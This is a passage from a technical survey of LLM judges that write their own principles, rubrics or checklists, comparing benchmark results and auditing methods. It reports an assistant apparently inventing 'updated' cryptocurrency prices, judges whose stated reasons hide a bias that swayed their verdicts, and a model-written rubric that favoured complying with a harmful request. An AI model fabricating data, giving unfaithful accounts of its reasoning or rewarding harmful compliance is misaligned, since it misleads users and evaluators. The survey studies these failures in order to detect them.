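Before training DeepSeek-GRM, Liu and colleagues tested whether principles help ordinary chat models. GPT-4o made four attempts at each question, writing principles and then scoring the answers. The researchers kept the principles from attempts whose scores agreed with the gold label and called them filtered principles. Later they added principles from the finished DeepSeek-GRM-27B. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench's hard chat questions and on IFEval, the part of PPE that tests precise instructions.

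| Judge | Principles | Hard chat (%) | IFEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 76.1 | 56.0 |
| GPT-4o | Its own | 75.9 | 55.6 |
| GPT-4o | Its own, filtered | 77.8 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-GRM's | 78.1 | 58.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B (chat version) | None | 59.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-2-27B (chat version) | Its own | 64.0 | 55.8 |
| Gemma-2-27B (chat version) | GPT-4o's, filtered | 68.0 | 57.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | Its own | 78.3 | 59.8 |
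| DeepSeek-GRM-27B | GPT-4o's, filtered | 77.0 | 58.5 |

GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles. Gemma gained almost five points on hard chat, where it started far behind, and nothing on IFEval.

Filtered principles helped both models, but the filter used the gold labels of the questions on which the judges were then tested, so it could not be applied to new, unlabeled questions. Even with that advantage, GPT-4o gained only 1.7 points on hard chat, or about eight of the 456 pairs. Every filtered set of principles had already accompanied a correct verdict once. If the principles largely decided the verdict, reusing them should have raised accuracy much more, so the successful attempts probably depended more on the critique than on the principles.

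DeepSeek-GRM's principles make a fairer test, because nobody used the gold labels to select them. GPT-4o's accuracy was 2.2 points higher on hard chat and 2.7 points higher on IFEval with these principles than with its own. This is direct evidence that DeepSeek-GRM learned in training to write principles that another model can use. The gains are about as large as the 2.4 points the judge lost without principles in the SPCT ablation. However, DeepSeek-GRM writes its principles with the answers in its input, so they can also carry its judgment of those answers.

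When DeepSeek-GRM used GPT-4o's filtered principles, its accuracy fell by 1.3 points on both sets. Its training may have fitted its critiques to the kind of principles it writes itself.

### Helpful and harmful rubrics for the same question

An average effect near zero could mean that the judge ignores its criteria, or that the effects of good and bad criteria cancel out. Kawabata and Sugawara distinguished between these possibilities in the preliminary experiments for C2. They used the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the worse answer has the more impressive style. They tested reasoning judges that they had trained on 5,000 preferences, and each judge's untrained base model wrote the rubrics.

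They first measured how far a single rubric $r$ changed the probability that the judge gave to the right answer $l$, where $c$ is the question with both answers:

$$\Delta = p(l \mid c, r) - p(l \mid c)$$

Most values were close to zero. With Tulu3-8B-SFT, harmful shifts clearly outnumbered helpful ones, while with Qwen3-8B the two were more evenly balanced.

They then sampled five rubrics for each question and had GPT-5 rate them from 1 to 5. For 300 questions, at least one rubric scored 4 or 5 and at least one scored 1 or 2. Accuracy on those questions depended heavily on which rubric the judge received:

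| Rubric | Tulu3-8B-SFT (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 61.0 |
| Chosen at random | 48.3 | 62.4 |
| Rated 4 or 5 | 58.5 | 74.7 |
| Rated 1 or 2 | 39.6 | 49.3 |

The rubrics clearly influenced the judges' verdicts. For both models, the average of the last two rows is within a point of the result for random rubrics, which fits the idea that the rubrics' helpful and harmful effects cancel out.

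The size of the effect is harder to interpret because GPT-5 had access to the correct verdict when it rated the rubrics. Its rating depended partly on how well a rubric distinguished the better answer from the other, so a rubric that just stated the correct verdict would have scored well. The 74.7% is therefore what Qwen3-8B can reach when its rubric is chosen using the correct verdict. Rating the rubrics from the question alone would have tested their quality better.

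Without any such selection, self-written rubrics changed the same judges' averages over four complete benchmarks only slightly. Tulu3, the weaker model, scored about two points lower, and Qwen3 scored about one point higher. In the SPCT test, by contrast, only the weaker model, Gemma, benefited.

Other judges may follow a rubric less closely than these did. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, reversed either the criterion or the answer and found that judges often failed to change their decisions to match. They also trained classifiers that could partly predict the judges' scores from the rubric text alone. Some of this predictability is expected, since answers fail demanding criteria more often whoever is judging. The reversals are stronger evidence, because a judge that correctly applies "mentions the maximum dose" should reach the opposite result for "does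 not mention the maximum dose".

### RubricBench and its human rubrics

Zhang and colleagues built RubricBench to measure how far model-written rubrics fall short of human ones. The same team published it at the ACL conference in July 2026 as Zhou, Zhang and colleagues. They took answer pairs from existing sets, including HelpSteer3, PPE and RewardBench 2, and kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

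- The request combines several requirements, some of them unstated. For example, an explanation of blockchain for grandparents should avoid jargon.
- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.
- Judge models make at least two distinct reasoning errors when they evaluate the pair.

This left 1,147 pairs, of which 36.5% are general chat, 23.9% coding, 23.8% science and mathematics, 8.8% instruction following and 7.0% safety.

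Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their versions. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes/no items, most often 4 to 6. Zhang and colleagues then ran the same judges with no rubric, with a rubric the judge wrote from the request, and with the human rubric.

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) | Human rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
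| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Every judge did better with its own rubric than with none, and much better with a human-written one. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from its own rubrics, but the other six judges gained only 1.6 to 6.5. Human rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, and the newer models gained almost as much from them as GPT-4o-mini did.

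The scores without a rubric are low partly because of how Zhang and colleagues chose the pairs. They included many pairs because the worse answer is more attractive or because judge models had reasoned badly about them. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse than a coin flip, so something must regularly draw it to the wrong answer. Any procedure that directs attention away from style should help on such pairs, so the gains from self-written rubrics may be larger here than on ordinary questions. About two thirds of DeepSeek's gain came from chat, where its accuracy rose from 26.5% to 61.3%, and it did not improve on science and mathematics.

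The paper is also inconsistent about the judge without a rubric. In the text, this judge gives a verdict with no explicit reasoning, but the printed prompt includes an instruction to reason first. If the text is accurate, some of the improvement could come from writing anything at all before the verdict, rather than from the rubric itself.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with people, which makes the large advantage of human rubrics more convincing. On 100 of the pairs, human evaluators chose the right answer 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics by Gemini. Gemini itself was right 83% and 54% of the time, respectively, so poor judging by models cannot explain the whole gap. No one judged without a rubric in the human test, so it does not show whether Gemini's rubrics misled people or merely failed to help. A human rubric also gives the judge a person's understanding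 of the request. The experiment shows that judges can use good criteria once they have them, but it is weaker evidence of how close they are to writing their own.

### What the models' rubrics missed

Zhang and colleagues compared the items in human-written and model-written rubrics for five prompting methods. Recall is the share of human-written items that the model's rubric also contains. The last column gives the share of the model's items that match no human-written item.

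| Prompting method | Items per rubric | Recall (%) | Unmatched items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |

CheckEval had the highest recall, possibly because people had written the broad criteria from which it starts.

The paper calls the unmatched share the hallucination rate, which is misleading because an item counts as hallucinated if it is missing from the human rubric, even if it is reasonable to check. The human rubrics are short by design. If a human rubric has 5 items, a model's rubric has 15, and each human item matches a different model item, recall is 100% but two thirds of the model's items count as hallucinated. The matching is also strict, so a general item does not match a specific one.

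In a separate rating, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored items from 1 to 5 for how necessary they were to the request. It gave the lowest score, for irrelevant or invented requirements, to 17.9% of model-written items and 10.1% of human-written ones, so most of the unmatched items were probably not invented. Low recall is the more serious fault, since even the best method missed almost half of what the annotators considered essential.

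The items missing from model-written rubrics are often those that the request does not state. In one case, a user asked for generic Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB queries and "handle all the cases". The human rubric required the answer to say that covering every case is unrealistic and to define which cases it supports. The model's rubric treated "all cases" as a requirement and added a particular parsing library and design pattern the user had not mentioned. With that rubric, the judge chose a partial converter presented as complete and rejected an answer that explained the problem and offered a converter for a limited set of queries.

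In another case, a user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric favoured the answer that asked for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured the answer that assumed 3% and calculated a result. This case is less clear-cut because many users would be happy with a calculation that stated its assumption.

The results were worst on safety, where judges using self-written rubrics were right on 25% to 39% of about 80 pairs, compared with 89% to 95% using human rubrics. One request was for a fetishistic description of a real singer's headless body. The human rubric required a refusal, but the model's rubric included vivid detail as a criterion, so it favored the answer that complied.

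Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often lack the safety awareness to propose such a requirement themselves. The rubrics were not the only cause, however, since DeepSeek-v3.2 scored 33.8% on safety with no rubric and 31.3% with its own. Also, under the printed prompt for writing rubrics, the writer is a specialist in instruction following and must turn every direct command into a check, so a harmful request naturally leads to a rubric for obeying it. A model can write suitable criteria for such a request, as EvalPlanner did when its plan for the discriminatory joke included a polite refusal as the reference answer.

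### Repeating the comparison with other judges

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, ran RubricBench again in June with a partly different set of judges.

| Judge | No rubric (%) | Own rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.1 | 51.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.2 | 59.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 57.9 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 56.5 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 63.7 | 57.6 |
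| GPT-5.4 | 61.1 | 60.3 |

In the repeat, self-written rubrics helped three judges and hurt four, with an average change of 0.2 points. GPT-4o-mini gained 6.5 points from them in the original study but lost 4.3 in the repeat. The main difference is its score without a rubric, which was 40.2% in the original study and 56.1% in the repeat, possibly because the prompt or the handling of answer order changed. The gain from self-written rubrics in the original study therefore depends heavily on a low baseline. The result for human rubrics changed much less, with GPT-OSS-120B scoring 84.7% in the original study and 83.1% in the repeat.

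Safety results also varied with the set-up. Gemini-3-Flash scored 50.0% on the safety pairs with its own rubrics and 36.3% without them, but in the original study it scored 25.3% with its own rubrics. GPT-5.4 lost about five points on safety and GPT-OSS-120B lost about eleven.

On ordinary benchmarks, self-written rubrics reduced accuracy more. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% over the categories of RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench without a rubric, and 78.5% with its own. It improved slightly on precise instructions, from 67.5% to 70.2%, but fell from 96.1% to 80.7% on ordinary chat. On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where criteria should help a judge look past style, it fell from 81.8% to 68.1%. Sun and colleagues suggest that generic criteria replaced a good overall impression without making the judgement sharper. The Qwen3-8B judge in C2, however, lost no accuracy on RM-Bench, scoring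 81.3% with or without its own rubrics.

The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also warns that a model-written rubric can be worse than none, citing the RRD experiments, in which GPT-4o lost 13 points on JudgeBench with naive rubrics. In all these cases, the rubric came from a prompted model. The original RubricBench study also mostly tested prompted models, so it could not show whether training solves the problem.

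Sun and colleagues included one model trained to write rubrics, the generator from Rubric-ARM. With its rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B judged 52.0% of pairs correctly, fewer than it did with no rubric or with rubrics it wrote itself. The generator had been trained to write for a particular 8-billion-parameter judge, but that judge's accuracy with its rubrics was only 48.6%. Reinforcement learning on verdicts improved Rubric-ARM's results on its own tests but did not prepare it for these pairs.

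Sun and colleagues think models write poor rubrics because the rubrics describe a good answer in general, whereas a judge needs criteria that separate two similar answers. Their method uses a model to identify what distinguishes the better answer from the worse one in many preference pairs, and collects these differences in a bank of about 1,000 criteria. For each new question, a small network takes only the request as input and selects six criteria from the bank, each with a learned weight, rather than writing new ones.

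With this bank, GPT-OSS-120B scored 82.8% on RubricBench, almost the same as with human rubrics. When the researchers built the bank by asking what makes a good response, the score fell to 73.5%. When they kept the selected criteria but weighted them equally, it fell to 64.3%. So much of the benefit comes from weights fitted to preference labels, which a judge writing its own rubric does not have.

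The bank also had an advantage on RubricBench, because its training data came from HelpSteer3, one of the benchmark's sources. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that shared long word sequences with the tests, but the bank can still reflect the same annotators' preferences. On the three ordinary benchmarks, the judge scored 87.2% with the bank, practically the same as its 87.0% without a rubric.

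The bank and the human rubrics mostly failed on different pairs. Only the bank led to the right answer on 152 pairs, and only the human rubric did on 155. Both failed on 42, not many more than the 33 expected if their errors were unrelated. When a user asked for help polishing a self-introduction, the bank led the judge to prefer a tidy list of suggestions, while the human rubric required a revised text and so favoured the answer that supplied one. Criteria can evidently be as accurate as a person's without resembling them, so recall of human items is an imperfect measure of a rubric's usefulness.

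### Expert criteria for medicine, dialogue and summaries

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared model-written rubrics with those in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark in which physicians wrote a separate rubric for each health question. Qwen3-14B wrote rubrics for 300 of the questions, and a smaller Qwen3 model scored physicians' answers with each set of rubrics. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.426, where 1 would mean the same ranking. Adding 20 randomly chosen physician rubrics to the prompt as examples raised the correlation to 0.466, and adding 20 from similar questions raised it to 0.545.

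One question came from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit. The physicians' rubric gave points for specific advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. Qwen3-14B's more general criteria were to list danger signs and recommend a transfer to a better-equipped facility.

It also contained a simpler error. Negative points are for faults, but the model gave −5 points to "Avoids suggesting any home management of complications without professional care", so an answer loses five points for meeting a desirable criterion. Five of the ten items have this error. The positive items add up to 17 and the negative ones to −17, so an answer that did everything right would score zero.

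This mistake probably helps explain why the physicians' answers averaged −0.035 with the model's rubrics and 0.366 with the physicians' own. A better prompt or a simple check could correct the signs even if the model's medical knowledge stayed the same. The correlation of 0.426 therefore reflects both weak criteria and faulty scoring, and it comes from one fairly small model.

Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026), in *Learning to Judge*, asked whether criteria written by one model work for another. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, each wrote a few criteria for a whole task rather than for each question. When different models applied Llama's criteria to dialogue, their scores agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.73 to 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement). On biomedical summaries, agreement was below 0.2 for every criterion from either Llama or GPT-4o.

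*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* concludes from this work that it is a mistake to write a rubric once and apply it with every model. The evidence for that is weak. On the biomedical summaries, GPT-4o's scores correlated at only 0.14 with human scores even when it used human criteria, compared with 0.81 on dialogue, so the models may be poor at judging biomedical summaries whoever writes the criteria. DeepSeek-GRM's principles and the bank of criteria also both worked with judges other than the ones that produced them. Siro and colleagues also found that models apply their own criteria consistently across prompts, but this does not show that their verdicts are accurate.

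### When a checklist is worth using

In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge should use a checklist for every question. GPT-4o wrote checklists in six ways, and eight judges applied them to 885 answer pairs from LLMBar, a set with unusually reliable human labels. Six of the eight judges were least accurate without a checklist.

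Those six were open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they had help from a stronger model. GPT-4o was the only judge that used its own checklists, and its results were mixed. It did best with checklists that included the expected content of a correct answer, such as the final form of a derivative. It did worst with checklists it had revised after giving itself feedback, even worse than with no checklist.

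The researchers then tried using checklists selectively. Each judge first compared a pair of answers ten times without a checklist, five times in each order, and received one only if enough of its verdicts disagreed. This significantly improved results in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. It brought no significant improvement on another dataset, InFoBench, where judges rated single answers from 1 to 5. Human experts agreed only moderately on those ratings, which makes any improvement harder to detect.

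On InFoBench, Furuhashi and colleagues found that more than half of all checklist items appeared in both the human and the GPT-4o versions. The overlap was much greater than in RubricBench, but the comparison was less strict, and InFoBench requests tend to state their requirements. If a user asks for a letter of about 250 words, both a person and a model will put the length on their checklists. RubricBench deliberately includes requirements that the reader has to infer.

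Finally, Furuhashi and colleagues took checklists that had made a 7-billion-parameter judge less accurate and removed the items one at a time. About 40% of the items were harmful, meaning that the judge's scores moved closer to the human scores when each was removed, though usually by very little. Yet the researchers read 102 harmful items and considered more than 85% of them usable, and most of those also appeared in human checklists. They take this as a sign that the human ratings were inconsistent. Alternatively, the small judge may have applied sound items badly.

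## Whether written criteria make a judgment easier to audit

Self-written criteria may help a reader see why a judge chose an answer and whether it chose well, even where they don't improve accuracy. In one example from Liu and colleagues, a scalar reward model gives two neuroscience study guides 0.4665 and 0.3209, and nothing in its output explains the difference. DeepSeek-GRM-27B lists four weighted criteria before scoring the same guides 8 and 9. One criterion, weighted at 30%, is the depth of the analogies the user had asked for. Chen and colleagues describe RM-R1's judgments as "highly interpretable and coherent", and EvalPlanner's separate plan is appealing for a similar reason.

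An auditor who has the question, the answers and the full judgment, but no gold label, can check three things:

1. Criteria: do they cover what matters for this request, with sensible weights and no invented requirements?
2. Execution: are the judge's statements about the answers true?
3. Verdict: does it follow from those statements and the stated weights?

A judgment can fail any one of these three checks and pass the other two. It can also fail a check and still reach the right verdict, so a judge's benchmark score is weak evidence of how it would do in an audit.

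### Auditing a failed judgment

Liu and colleagues print one of DeepSeek-GRM-27B's failures in full. A user asked for a table of five little-known cryptocurrencies priced under a dollar, with real-time prices and price targets. The assistant supplied one, and the user replied that the real-time prices were wrong. In Answer 1, the assistant admits that it has no live data and explains how to research coins. In Answer 2, it lists five "updated" prices, recommends price-tracking sites and warns about the risks of investing.

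The judge wrote six criteria. The table below has "yes" wherever its analysis credits an answer with meeting one.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate real-time prices | 30 | No | Yes |
| Guidance on analysis | 20 | Yes | No |
| Updated table | 15 | No | Yes |
| Risk disclosure | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommended resources | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Clarity and structure | 15 | Yes | No |
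| Total | 100 | 55 | 65 |

Answer 2 wins by this count, but the judge gave answer 1 a score of 7 and answer 2 a score of 5. The gold label prefers answer 2.

The verdict does not seem to follow from the execution, though a more generous reading is possible. The judge wrote that answer 1 "lacks" in two areas and that answer 2 does "poorly" in two others. If doing well earns 80% of a criterion's weight, lacking earns 40% and doing poorly earns 10%, answer 1 wins 66 to 59.5. The prompt also lists four general criteria, such as usefulness and relevance, and asks for an overall score without giving a formula. So the mismatch could come from poor arithmetic, unstated partial credit or considerations the judge left out of its analysis.

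The execution contains a clear error, because answer 1 has no risk disclosure and its total should be 45. The judge also credited answer 2 with accurate prices, although it could not check them. Nothing suggests that the assistant had live data when it wrote answer 2. If it made the prices up, answer 2 loses 30 points and drops to 35, and it arguably also loses the 15 points for the table, because that criterion requires correct prices. Answer 1 would then win, as the judge decided, but for reasons that contradict the judge's analysis.

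The criteria also don't mention honesty, although the main difference between the answers is that one admits it lacks data. That difference makes the gold label debatable. Liu and colleagues treat the verdict as wrong and attribute it to the judge's inability to check facts such as real-time prices, and possibly to unbalanced weights.

An auditor could find none of this in a pair of scalar scores, but can find only some of the problems by reading the written judgment. Finding the missing disclosure meant rereading answer 1, and deciding whether the prices were real requires information from outside the judgment.

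### Where judgments usually fail

In Liu and colleagues' small sample of wrong verdicts, the principles were mostly sound and the error was usually in the critique. Sometimes the weights were wrong, and in a few cases the person checking disagreed with the gold label. If the sample is representative, an auditor should concentrate on the critique. That is also the most laborious part to check, because the auditor has to repeat the counting, pattern matching or expert assessment that the judge got wrong.

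RubricBench's results suggest that the problem is in the criteria instead, since judges did far better with human rubrics than with their own. The two findings are compatible because a list of principles can look reasonable and still omit the requirement that separates the answers, as in the cryptocurrency case. RubricBench also favours requests with unstated requirements, which judges can easily leave out of their rubrics.

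Even with human rubrics, the best judges in RubricBench were wrong on about 15% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues describe four ways in which judges misapply a correct rubric, with a case of each:

- The rubric required a complete replacement for a function that places planets. The judge noted that answer B supplied only a patch, then chose B for its better explanation.
- The rubric required a real NFL quarterback and a screenplay format. The judge noted that both answers failed the NFL requirement, then chose the one that met four of the five items, as if all items mattered equally.
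- Both answers to a question about hydration met every item. The judge broke the tie with a consideration of its own, "healthy hydration practices".
- Neither answer to a request for a database query converter did the job. One would not compile, and the other compiled but had only comments where the conversion code should be. The judge chose the second instead of rejecting both.

Only the planet case is a clear failure to follow the rubric. In the other three, the rubric did not rank its items or give a rule for when both answers pass or both fail, and the judge had to choose one answer. But in all four, a reader can find the problem in the judge's own text, which is an advantage of written criteria.

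Researchers can also check the third step across many judgments at once. They fit a formula that predicts a judge's overall scores from its scores on the separate criteria. *Schematic adherence* is the share of the variation in the overall scores that this formula explains, so 1 is a perfect fit. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites values from an earlier study that range from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. A low value suggests that something outside the rubric affects the verdicts. A high value is harder to interpret, because the judge's general impression of an answer could determine both the separate scores and the overall one.

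The closest match to the three-part audit comes from Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*. Their method, DeCert, scores a judge's reasons for soundness (are the claims supported?), coverage (do they address the important differences?) and decision support (do they justify the verdict?). For decision support, let $d_k$ be the comparison on criterion $k$, from −1 (answer 2 is much better) to 1 (answer 1 is much better), and let $\omega_k$ be the criterion's share of the total weight. The verdict $v$ is 1 for answer 1 and −1 for answer 2. The score is

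$$S = \frac{1+B}{2}, \qquad B = \min_{d}\; v\sum_k \omega_k d_k$$

where the minimum covers every set of comparisons that fits the judge's verified statements. A score above 0.5 means that the verdict holds even on the least favourable reading.

Suppose each stated advantage in the cryptocurrency case could be anything from negligible to complete. In the worst case for answer 1, its two advantages are worth nothing and answer 2's are worth 45%, so $B$ is −0.45 and the score is 0.275. The opposite verdict would score only 0.325, so the judge's analysis is too vague to justify either verdict.

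DeCert also uses these scores in training. When several sampled judgments all reach the right verdict, it pairs the best-supported one with the worst-supported one for DPO. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 76.2% on RM-Bench, compared with 73.5% when only the verdict determined the training data. However, the criteria and weights come from a policy set in advance, so DeCert does not test whether a judge has chosen the right ones. The checks are also carried out by other models, which can make mistakes.

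### How reliably judges apply one criterion

Peng and colleagues measured execution separately in RuVerBench (June 2026), the benchmark they also used for the voting tests described earlier. It has 2,458 human-labelled pairs of a criterion and an output. Its research reports average about 7,100 tokens, and its records of coding agents' work average about 49,400. The table shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on criteria the output meets and its accuracy on criteria the output doesn't meet, so guessing scores 50%.

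| Judge | Research reports (%) | Coding records (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best models score close to the human annotators, whose own scores may be slightly inflated because the final labels were made by reconciling their labels. But a judge that is right on 89.4% of criteria would get every item in a five-item rubric right only 57% of the time, if its errors are independent. An auditor therefore can't assume that every item is correct, though the verdict may still be right when one item is wrong.

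The judge models' two main mistakes were accepting partial evidence as full compliance and adding conditions that the criterion didn't contain. In a simplified example of the first, a coding assistant had hidden instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention that rule. It refused to paste a key but cited the rule as its reason. The criterion was whether the assistant had avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge answered yes because the assistant had kept the key secret.

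*Agent-ValueBench* (2026) found similar leniency. Three psychologists and a model judge scored rubric items from 0 to 2, and they agreed exactly on 91.8% of 1,080 items. When they disagreed, the model most often gave a 2 where the psychologists gave a 1.

Judges that write their own criteria may do worse than RuVerBench suggests, because they usually apply the whole list in one response. When Peng and colleagues put four or five criteria about a coding record into one call, every model they tested became less accurate, often by more than ten points. For research reports, the changes were small and mixed. The researchers had also removed ambiguous criteria, which a judge writing its own criteria may well produce.

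### Why a readable criterion may not be the cause

A judgment can pass all three checks and still give a misleading account of how the judge reached its verdict. The judge reads the answers directly, so they can influence the verdict independently of the criteria. Suppose neat formatting makes the judge more likely to choose answer A. It may also make the judge more likely to write "clear structure" as a criterion and to praise A for it. The criterion, the execution and the verdict then agree, but the verdict might have been the same without the criterion.

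Whether a judge's stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they determined its verdict, is a separate question from whether they are good. Wang and colleagues tested 19 models and found that even the best recovered only about 40% of the reasons human experts gave. This measures agreement with experts rather than faithfulness, because a judge could give unusual reasons that did determine its verdict, or copy the experts' reasons after choosing on other grounds.

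The clearest evidence that a judge's stated reasons can omit what influenced its choice comes from experiments with irrelevant labels. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) labelled one answer as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. On factual questions, the swap changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, yet GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku's choices shifted by 71 points, and it never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on factual questions, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. An auditor who read only the reasons would have missed most of this bias.

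These models are now old, and their output format put the choice before the reason, which invites justification after the fact. Writing criteria first corrects that order but may not be enough. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, warn that a judge can use set criteria to rationalise a preference it already has. They propose that the judge write notes on each criterion with quoted evidence, be unable to edit them afterwards, and have to base its scores on them. On a dataset of 1,000 summaries, this method made verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to misleading labels than the baseline methods did. An auditor can also look up each quotation.

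Some judges may not need their written reasons. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges that gave only a verdict and found that Qwen3-30B became much less consistent on difficult comparisons, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved. If a judge performs equally well without an explanation, the explanation is weak evidence of how it decides.

### Testing whether a criterion matters

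A direct test is to change a criterion and have the judge repeat the execution and verdict:

| Change | Result if the criterion matters |
|---|---|
| Delete it | Support falls for the answer it favoured |
| Swap it for one that favours the other answer | Support moves towards the other answer |
| Reverse its meaning | The judge's finding on that item reverses, and the verdict may change |

The judge has to write a new execution each time a criterion is changed, because the old one would still contain the effects of the original criterion. It also needs several runs with each version, since verdicts vary by chance. If it chooses answer A in 16 of 20 runs with a criterion and 15 of 20 without it, there is no sign of an effect. Deleting a criterion can also miss a real influence, because a judge will probably check the arithmetic in a mathematics answer whether or not "accuracy" is on its list,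 and a similar criterion may have the same effect as the deleted one. Swapping or reversing the criterion is a better test in those cases.

Two experiments described earlier effectively made this swap. In the C2 tests, Qwen3-8B was about 25 points more accurate with good rubrics than with poor ones. Replacing GPT-4o's own principles with DeepSeek-GRM's raised GPT-4o's accuracy by two or three points. Criteria can therefore strongly affect verdicts, but how much depends on the judge and the criteria.

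Bagaria and colleagues reported the reversal test mentioned in the previous section in September 2026. They tested a single judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on health questions with criteria written by clinicians. When they reversed a criterion and kept the answer, the judge changed its decision in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. When they kept the criterion and compared an answer written to meet it with one written to violate it, the decision changed in 37.7% of 493 pairs. A perfect judge would have changed its decision nearly every time. The test materials may have caused some of the failures, because a small model wrote the reversed criteria and the paired answers, although the researchers checked their quality.

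The study's classifiers used only the text of a criterion and predicted the judge's decisions better than chance, with some scores above 0.8, even after the researchers adjusted for unequal numbers of passes and failures. Bagaria and colleagues do not claim that the wording caused the decisions, but they do say that limited model capacity does not explain the result. That is hard to establish with one 7-billion-parameter judge. On RuVerBench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model from 2024, was barely better than chance on research reports, while the newer Qwen3.5-9B reached 88.1%.

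### Which checks decide a verdict

With current judges and a fixed scoring rule, the criteria can determine the verdict almost entirely. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to judge reports on the security of simulated cloud systems. The researchers had planted the security problems, so they knew which reports were correct. A report passed only if the judge answered "yes" to every check.

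Of the correct reports, 95.8% passed with six hand-written checks per system, but only 4.2% passed with twelve checks written by Claude Opus 5.5. Every flawed report failed under both rubrics, and replacing the judge changed these figures by only a few points. Most of the generated checks that failed correct reports required something outside the task, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Each check may look reasonable to an auditor, but if ten checks each wrongly failed 5% of correct reports, independently of one another, only about 60% of correct reports would pass all ten.

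Asgari and colleagues work out each check's share of the outcome with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. Add the checks to an empty rubric in random order, and the report fails as soon as the first check with a "no" arrives. If $m$ checks have a "no", each is equally likely to come first, so each gets a share of $1/m$ and the others get nothing. The study illustrates this with four checks and five outputs:

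| Output | True label | Checks answered "no" | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flawed | A | 1 |
| 2 | Flawed | A, B | 1/2 |
| 3 | Flawed | B, C, D | 1/3 |
| 4 | Correct | D | 1 |
| 5 | Correct | None | – |

Check A gets 1.5 units of credit for catching flawed outputs, and it is the only check that catches output 1. Check D gets a third of a unit of credit and a full unit of blame for failing output 4, which is correct. Deleting D would let output 4 pass, and B and C would still catch output 3. An auditor could also delete either B or C without changing a verdict, but deleting both would leave D as the only check that catches output 3. The auditor therefore has to recalculate the shares of credit and blame after each deletion.

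A program can do this from the recorded answers without running the judge again, as long as no answer depends on the other checks in the list. That was nearly true here. Changing the length of the list altered 2.1–3.5% of answers, while repeating the same test altered up to 3.2%. The calculation shows how the answers to the checks produced the verdict, but not why the judge answered "no". It also depends on the rule that every check must pass, so it can't explain a holistic verdict like EvalPlanner's.

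### What happens when a model revises its own rubric

An auditor might ask a model to find and correct faults in a rubric. Asgari and colleagues tried this for four rounds, starting from the hand-written checks. In two runs with Claude Opus, the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97.2% to 5.6% in one and 11.1% in the other. The model had mainly added checks for advice on fixing the problems, which the task did not require.

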